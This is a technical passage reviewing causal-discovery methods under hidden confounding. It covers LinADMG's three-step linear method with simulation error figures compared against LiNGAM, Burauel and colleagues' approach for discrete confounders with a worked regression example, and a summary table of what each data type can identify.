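The evidence comes from simulations with three latent factors, in which the method recovered the correct arrows in both graphs tested. The third factor was less clearly separated from its cause, as the theory predicts. In an April 2026 revision, Ng and colleagues simplified the description of this mixing and withdrew their claim to a stronger result than Jin and Syrgkanis (2023). Under both results, the factors can be recovered to the same degree, but the earlier one requires interventions on single factors and knowledge of which interventions share a target.

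### Hidden confounders among measured variables

If the data record the variables themselves, a confounder can stay hidden. Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding*, published in October, study linear systems of the form

X = BX + N,

where X is a list of measured variables, B contains their direct effects on each other, and N contains everything else that affects them, including hidden confounders. A confounder of two variables usually makes their entries in N dependent. The method, LinADMG, has three steps:

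1. It uses differences between environments to recover the noise terms N, up to their order and scale.
2. It uses the absence of causal loops to match each noise term to its variable, which determines B and therefore every arrow.
3. It tests each pair of noise terms for dependence. A dependent pair indicates a hidden common cause.

B must be the same in every environment, and the measured variables must not affect the hidden ones. The noise must also change between environments in a way that makes the first step possible, for example by each environment rescaling the noise terms by sufficiently different amounts. Unlike many earlier methods, LinADMG allows normally distributed noise and lets a pair of variables have both an arrow between them and a confounder. If the variables include V and a numerical label Y, it could distinguish Y → V from V ← U → Y, or detect both.

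The third step can miss confounders whose effects cancel. Suppose U₁ and U₂ are independent normal variables with equal variances. If one noise term is U₁ + U₂ and another is U₁ − U₂, the two terms are independent despite sharing both causes. Xu and colleagues therefore assume no such cancellation when they prove that the method finds every confounded pair. The arrows are correct even without this assumption. The method does not recover the confounders themselves.

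In one set of simulations with ten measured variables and 20 arrows, Xu and colleagues varied the confounding density (the number of arrows among the hidden variables divided by the number of hidden variables). LiNGAM is an older method that assumes no hidden confounding. A missing, wrongly added or reversed link counts as an error, and the figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Confounding density | Errors in arrows, LinADMG | Errors in arrows, LiNGAM | Errors in confounded pairs, LinADMG |
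|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.05 | 0.05 | 6.75 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 9.30 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 7.35 | 18.45 | 8.25 |

LinADMG's errors in arrows grow with the confounding density, but much more slowly than LiNGAM's. Without confounding, LiNGAM is almost perfect, while LinADMG wrongly identifies about seven pairs as confounded. LinADMG's results also vary widely between runs. At a density of 1, the standard deviation of its errors in arrows is 9.05, which is larger than their average. At a density of 0.5, tripling the number of environments reduced its errors in arrows from 4.50 to 1.10.

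The linearity assumption matters. Xu and colleagues also used simulated data based on a real manufacturing line, with some variables hidden. They scored the recovered arrows by F1, which is 1 when every arrow is correct and 0 when none is. The best score was 0.085 with the original nonlinear mechanisms and rose to 0.508 when they replaced those mechanisms with linear ones.

### When the confounder has few values

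*Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models* (Burauel, Eberhardt and Besserve, 2024) estimates the effect of a measured variable T on an outcome Y when a hidden confounder U affects both. The method needs only one data set, but it assumes that U has a finite number of values.

An example shows why this restriction helps. Suppose Y = T + noise, and U divides the data into two equal groups. In one group, T and the noise both average 0. In the other, T averages 4 and the noise averages 8. Within each group, T has a variance of 1 and is independent of the noise. In the pooled data, T has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 13 with Y, so ordinary regression estimates a slope of 2.6. Within either group, the slope is 1, which is the true effect. Because the groups form clusters, an analyst can estimate this slope from the data without a record of U.

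The general result allows mechanisms made of several linear pieces. They must be continuous and invertible in the noise, and the noise must be normal within each group. We must also know that T comes before Y. Burauel and colleagues then recover the mechanism Y = f(T, N), up to a linear rescaling of the noise N, and calculate

E[Y | do(T = t)] = average of f(t, N) over the whole distribution of N.

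Cases with T = t may have unusual values of the noise N, so averaging over all the noise, rather than only the noise in those cases, removes the confounding. The effect of T is identifiable even if the distribution of U is not. If T is a purely confounded feature, its estimated effect should be zero. If Y causes T, the assumed order is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

### What each kind of data can recover

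This table shows what can be recovered from each kind of data when there is a hidden confounder. Each entry also depends on the technical conditions of the relevant theorem.

| Data available | Core factor S | Non-causal factor V | Confounder U | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data set | As a block, if the label depends on S alone and its probabilities differ for every value of S | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general, but the effect of a measured variable on a later one is identifiable if U is discrete |
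| Several environments | If the distribution of S stays the same while V changes, or under LaCIM's conditions | Under LaCIM's conditions | Only if U leaves its own trace in the input | Among latent factors that include U, or among measured variables with linear effects |
| Interventions | If they change V and leave the distribution of S the same | If others change S and leave the distribution of V the same | Only if U leaves its own trace in the input | From any variable that someone can set |
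| Paired views | If both views share S and differ in V | Only with other pairs that share V and differ in S | Not in general | Not without further assumptions |
| Proxies for U | Not by themselves | Not by themselves | Its distribution, if U is discrete, but not which value is which | Not by themselves |
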